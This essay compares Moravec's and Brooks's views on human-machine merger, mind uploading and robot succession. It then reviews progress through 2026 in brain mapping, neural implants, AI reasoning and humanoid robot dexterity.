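The philosopher Andy Clark objects to the picture of a feeble brain surrounded by clever gadgets. He quotes a writer who worries that however dazzling the peripherals become, "the CPU is a human being". Clark thinks the writer wrongly assumes that minds are fixed and technology can only prop them up, when tools can change the mind itself. Brooks reports that monkeys came to control a robot arm as though it were their own, which gives Clark some support, though learning to use a new arm doesn't make a brain think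 faster.

A person could escape the limit by replacing the slow parts of the brain as well. Replacing all of them would amount to uploading the mind gradually, which was one of the routes Moravec described. So merged people could keep up with the machines indefinitely only by uploading their minds, which Brooks thought might be impossible for centuries.

### Moravec's rules for enhanced humans

Moravec, too, had expected people to take machine parts into their bodies. In his 1994 talk, he called pacemakers, artificial hearts, powered limbs and night vision devices "faint hints" of what was coming. He thought engineers could probably replace every part of a person's body and brain with something better and still preserve the person.

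Moravec worried about how humans who turned into expandable robots would behave. Unlike a robot built to enjoy obeying the law, a human comes with inherited needs and motives, and Moravec thought it took "force, indoctrination and constant vigilance" to counter them. Without built-in corporate law or some other restraint, these transformed humans might trample the planet on purpose or by accident. He didn't think a simple ban would work, because some people would transform themselves in secret, and the authorities would face ugly confrontations when they found out.

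Under Moravec's compromise, people on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there as an Ex. As a small hedge, Moravec thought, voters might let such a person leave behind one copy, psychologically modified to prefer staying. The laws built into companies would also limit the powers they could sell to people.

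Under Moravec's rules, most of the people in Brooks's forecast could stay on Earth at first. A cochlear implant or a robotic leg surely falls within human bounds, and a schoolchild's Internet implant perhaps does. But Brooks relies on people staying "a step ahead" of superhuman robots to keep humanity safe, and those people would exceed the limit on intelligence and have to leave Earth.

### What remains in dispute

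Brooks and Moravec are closer on when humanlike machines might arrive than their reputations suggest. Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. In 2008 Brooks strongly suspected that truly humanlike artificial intelligence wouldn't arrive before 2030. He listed four abilities it would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought getting there might take ten years or a hundred. They differ more over implants, which Brooks expects to spread before stand-alone superhuman machines exist.

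They also disagree about who can safely hold great power. Brooks would control the robots and let people enhance themselves. Moravec would control both, but he trusts a well-designed robot more than an enhanced human. Moravec is more convincing about human motives, since an implant that makes someone cleverer doesn't make them kinder. His confidence in robots is less convincing, because it depends on engineers getting the built-in laws right.

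Finally, Brooks and Moravec disagree about whether a separate successor will appear at all. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Brooks says "the crux of my argument" is that people and robots will come to be made of the same material. People will add silicon and steel to their bodies, while engineers start to build robots from biological materials. His colleague Tom Knight had already engineered bacteria to do very simple computations. But two groups made of the same material can still have separate interests, as people and chimpanzees do.

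Brooks's argument also doesn't address whether it would be bad for robots to replace us. Moravec holds that robot successors would be acceptable, even admirable, because they would be our children. Brooks responds by predicting that they won't replace us. We need to decide whether Moravec's successors would be worthy only if that prediction is wrong. In that case, Brooks has given no reason to resist them, and his view that machines could have genuine emotions and deserve rights removes one of the usual reasons.

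A complete merger might count as succession. Brooks comes close to saying so on page 236 of *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reproduced in the course slides *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. He predicts that people will redesign their bodies as freely as they now redesign machines, and tells readers not to worry about robots taking over, because "We will be taking over from ourselves". If people replaced every biological part, intelligent machines would shape the future, as Moravec predicted. Such people might also have unfamiliar minds. Johnson (2003), in *More machine than flesh*, points out that if intelligence depends on the body, as Brooks believes, adding parts to the body should change how a person experiences the world.

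Still, how people get there matters. In Moravec's forecast they retire and watch their successors leave, whereas in Brooks's they become the successors, one operation at a time, and nobody has to die or hand anything over. That difference depends on people being able to get implants and free to refuse them. Johnson objects that Brooks pays too little attention to inequality, since some people will be able to get implants and others won't. And if a child without an implant has no chance in the test, refusing isn't much of a choice. People without implants, whether they refused them or couldn't get them, would still be an "us" that enhanced humans could take over from.

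Both positions have prominent defenders today. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that no authority speaks for all humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and surpass the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Like Moravec, he thinks people could see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them. But he counts augmented humans as possible successors, so Brooks's merger would also be a succession by his definition.

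Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, shares Brooks's hope that people will merge with machines. Brooks expected medicine, fashion and competition to bring the merger about, but Musk is much less confident that people will keep up with artificial intelligence without a deliberate effort, and he promotes the merger as a remedy. In Neuralink's summer 2025 update, he said that a person's output, averaged over a day, is less than one bit per second, and he wants implants to raise it enormously.

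## What has happened since to brain copying, implants and machines

Several of the dates that Moravec and Brooks predicted have passed. Moravec predicted computing power well and robots badly, and Brooks expected Internet implants much too soon.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer does ten trillion operations a second | Moravec, 1988 | Before 2010 | Met |
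| A personal computer does the same | Moravec, 1988 | About 2030 | Met early |
| Robots with general perception, handling and movement | Moravec, 1994 | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Universal robots that learn by reward and punishment | Moravec, 1994 | 2010–2020 | Missed, though robots in laboratories learn this way |
| Universal robots that reason | Moravec, 1994 | 2030–2040 | Not yet due |
| Ordinary people are comfortable with a wireless Internet implant | Brooks, 2003 | 2020 | Missed |
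| No truly humanlike AI | Brooks, 2008 | Before 2030 | Not yet due |
| Perhaps no downloading of a person's mind | Brooks, 2002 | For 300 to 400 years | Not yet due |

In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer did a quadrillion calculations a second and cost roughly $100 million, or about $1 million for each ten trillion. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, does about 100 trillion a second, which matches even the higher requirement Moravec had adopted by 2008. A graphics card does simple arithmetic in parallel and can't run every program at that speed, but Moravec was, if anything, too cautious about raw computing power.

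### Copying brains

Moravec imagined a robot surgeon copying a brain while its owner was awake, but laboratories map a brain only after the animal has died. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

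The resulting map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which, but little about how strong a connection is or how readily a neuron fires. To measure those, researchers have to record from a living brain, and no method has yet captured single pulses from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Moravec's surgeon has both kinds of data from the same individual, which researchers rarely have. The surgeon also tunes the program by comparing its output with the tissue's, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that observing a brain's activity is often not enough to determine a model's parameters. Researchers also have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

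The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, was the first animal to have its neural connections mapped, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Researchers have since mapped the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In mice, they have mapped only parts of the brain. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimeter containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, according to Startbase.

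The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled, and mapping them requires more correction by hand.

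Researchers still have to turn a brain map into a working brain. Models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviors, and in March 2026 a virtual fruit fly from the company Eon Systems drew millions of views. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the mechanism. Each simulated neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which fades over time, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. When virtual dust settles on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity spreads through the connectome to neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly steers toward food by taste, stops to groom itself, and eats.

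Eon Systems's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body's software produces the walking and the brain model only switches it on. It adds that even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behavior in such a body. The foundation doesn't report having tested this, but Eon's own account supports much of the complaint. Eon uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 command neurons and sets by hand how strongly each affects movement. It calls the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behavior. The feeding and grooming are better evidence, because the brain model had already produced the right command signals before anyone connected it to a body.

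Moravec's surgeon stopped at the brainstem, and Eon's model stops at a similar place. It leaves out the nerve cord that turns commands from the fly's brain into steps, so someone had to supply that part. This supports Brooks's view that the body contributes a good deal to behavior, though it doesn't show that engineers can't copy the nerve cord too. The model also represents a generic fly, and Carboncopies Foundation points out that an upload would have to carry a particular individual's memories, which are what Moravec's patients want to preserve.

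Brooks's objection about hormones holds for these models. Eon Systems says that hormonal changes, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from its virtual fly. Because the virtual fly can't get full, it doesn't change its response to sugar as a real fly does. Zanichelli and colleagues find that models throughout the field still mostly omit the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and that researchers struggle to track these chemicals in living brains. The omission could also matter for consciousness. In the 2008 report by Zorpette and Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote that people are conscious only while such substances constantly bathe the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Kurzweil may still be right that hormones are easier to model than neurons, but nobody has yet built a whole-brain model that would seriously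 test his claim.

Faster computers won't fix this. Researchers have already used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simple neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers lack data and don't know which biological details a faithful copy needs. Brooks raised the same difficulty with his suspicion about the juice. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains.

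Zanichelli and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Moravec's easier route, a computer worn like eyeglasses that learns to imitate its owner. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might copy the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Years of video would hold much more, but still only what the owner did and said.

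### Implants in patients

The cochlear implant, the first device on Brooks's list, has become an established treatment. About one million had been implanted by 2022, when the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng published *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant*. The number of users is somewhat lower, since many people have one in each ear.

Retina chips took longer. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which surgeons put a two-millimeter-wide chip under the retina of 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A camera on the person's glasses sends an infrared image to the chip, which stimulates the surviving cells. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read substantially smaller letters than before. Nineteen participants had serious complications, mostly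 within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early complications cleared up.

Brain implants have reached far fewer people. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whom the nerve disease ALS had left barely intelligible. A computer decoded the words he was trying to say with 97.5 percent accuracy, and he could converse at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, has moved a computer cursor by thought since 2024. Some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and the company had to rewrite its software to recover the lost performance. Neuralink had implanted twelve people by September 2025.

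None of these devices gives a healthy person more than normal ability. Thirty-two words a minute is life-changing for someone who otherwise can't be understood, but it is about a fifth of ordinary talking speed. The retinal glasses can zoom in, which healthy eyes can't do, but the picture is coarse and has no color. The trials show the risks a healthy volunteer would have to accept, but they enrolled only people with severe disabilities, so they can't show what an implant might do for anyone else. Brooks was right that medicine would pay for the difficult research. He also predicted that healthy people would want the same devices, which hasn't started to happen.

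### Thinking before handling

Moravec expected robots to handle things first and reason last, but machines have developed in nearly the opposite order. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in the same branch of mathematics. OpenAI (2026) published it with a computer-checked version and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

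Moravec's account of evolution explains this better than his schedule does. If reasoning needs far less computing power than seeing and moving, a program with no body should have mastered reasoning first. Moravec put reasoning last because he expected intelligence to develop inside robots, as it had in animals.

Brooks made a similar mistake. Zorpette and Horgan reported that he expected humanlike machines to be "embodied as robots" and to emerge gradually among people. The most capable systems so far have no bodies, though companies are now giving them bodies. *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* (Rogers, 2026) describes a plan for a single AI that can move from one robot body to another. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that a humanoid running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent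 success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

These results weaken the claim that a mind has to develop in a body before it can control one, but they are weaker evidence that robots can cope with the physical world. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, distinguishes a machine that only responds to its surroundings from one that also deals with forces, weight and contact. He thinks companies train their robots as if they were "characters in video games", a description that more or less fits the humanoid in the Artificial Analysis test. The Mercedes robot handled real parts, which answers his complaint in January that humanoids had shown no practical work, although a production line is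 much tidier than a kitchen.

Moravec said his hardware argument would fail if robots with as much computing power as a brain still lacked some human skill. A $1,999 graphics card now supplies that much power, by his estimate of what the brain has, and robots still can't use their hands as a child does. He could fairly reply that the power has been this cheap for only about two years, and that he always expected the programs to take time. That reply will be hard to defend if robots are still clumsy in the mid-2030s.

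### Brooks's four abilities

Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* later spelled out the four childhood abilities from his 2008 essay, which he had thought machines might take ten years or a hundred to achieve. He wants them judged by someone who has spent a long time with both the machine and children of the right age, rather than by a formal test, so any verdict is partly a matter of opinion.

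A two-year-old can recognize an oddly shaped chair as a chair, pick out a rock to sit on, and recognize giraffes for life after seeing one drawing. AI has become much better at this kind of recognition. In 2008 Koch and Tononi wrote that no program came close to concisely describing what was happening in a picture, and chatbots now do so routinely. But they learned from vastly more pictures than a child ever sees, and Brooks counts learning from a single example as part of the ability.

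Chatbots handle hypotheticals and complicated sentences better than any four-year-old. But a four-year-old also knows when to speak, reads tone of voice, and can tell from a glance which of several people a remark is meant for. So a machine would probably pass in a written conversation but might well fail at a family dinner. Brooks admits he was too optimistic in expecting a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025. He thinks language models still need some form of lasting memory beyond the text they are processing.

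The eight-year-old's social understanding is the hardest to judge. Children of that age know that other people can believe false things. If someone leaves the room and an experimenter moves a toy from one box to another, the child expects that person to look in the first box. Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, found that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of written puzzles of this kind, about as many as six-year-olds. Later models are far stronger. But Brooks refuses to accept this sort of performance as proof of competence.

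Dexterity is the clearest failure and the main reason ten years was too short. No robot can do the range of things a six-year-old can do in an unfamiliar house, such as tying shoelaces, eating with chopsticks and picking up a cat. Brooks writes that progress on robot hands with fingers has been very slow, and that suction grippers have improved much more.

### What Brooks expects now

Brooks predicts that robots' dexterity in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He told Deccan Herald that he wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid robot, because the powerful machinery that keeps it upright is dangerous when it falls. He also thinks companies are training their robots on the wrong data. Video can't teach a robot what fingers feel, and people have no way to record and share touch as they do images and language. Other roboticists answer that they can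 add touch sensors, or collect data while a person operates the robot remotely. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics objects that a robot can be useful without human-level hands. That is surely true in a warehouse, but Moravec's prediction requires robots that can take over the entire economy.

Homes also remain difficult for robots. In July, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. He has some authority here because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He expects no machine with a continuous existence like a mouse's before 2030, and no robot that seems as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

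He is more generous about learning software. In November, Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, granted that neural networks and learning by reward have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another from 1712 until about 1900, before gasoline replaced it in automobiles. He says current methods might also stop succeeding, though he doesn't know when. The comparison is a good reason to keep researching alternatives, but it is little help in predicting the next ten years, because steam's successes continued for nearly two centuries.

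In 2008 Brooks's upper figure for the four abilities was a hundred years. Deccan Herald has since reported that he plans a book on why humans won't create intelligence artificially for another 300. Machines have improved enormously since 2008, so he must either expect the remaining problems to be much harder than he once thought or mean something more demanding by intelligence. His predictions about the mouse and the dog suggest the second. He wants a creature that looks after itself and carries on from one day to the next, and proving theorems doesn't require that.

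### The pace of implants and of AI

Brooks's merger protects people only if new abilities reach them as implants soon after machines have them. So far the delay can't be measured, because no implant has given a healthy person any ability that AI has gained since 2002. In that time, implants have gone from restoring hearing to restoring some reading and speech, while stand-alone AI has advanced from playing chess to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove.

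In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) points out that another copy of a program costs nothing to make, while hardware takes longer to spread. Even software, he says, typically needs 20 years or more. He was writing about language models and humanoid robots, but by his reasoning a new ability should reach machines first and people's heads much later.

People have gained from AI without surgery. In the report by Zorpette and Horgan, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge remarked that a trained person with a well-equipped computer could already look very smart, and he expected displays in front of the eyes to extend the effect. Anyone with a chatbot now has far more help than he described. This loose merger of people and machines has spread much faster than brain implants. But the same AI also works without a user, so using it doesn't keep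 a person ahead of it. Even without implants, people are still much better than robots at handling ordinary objects.
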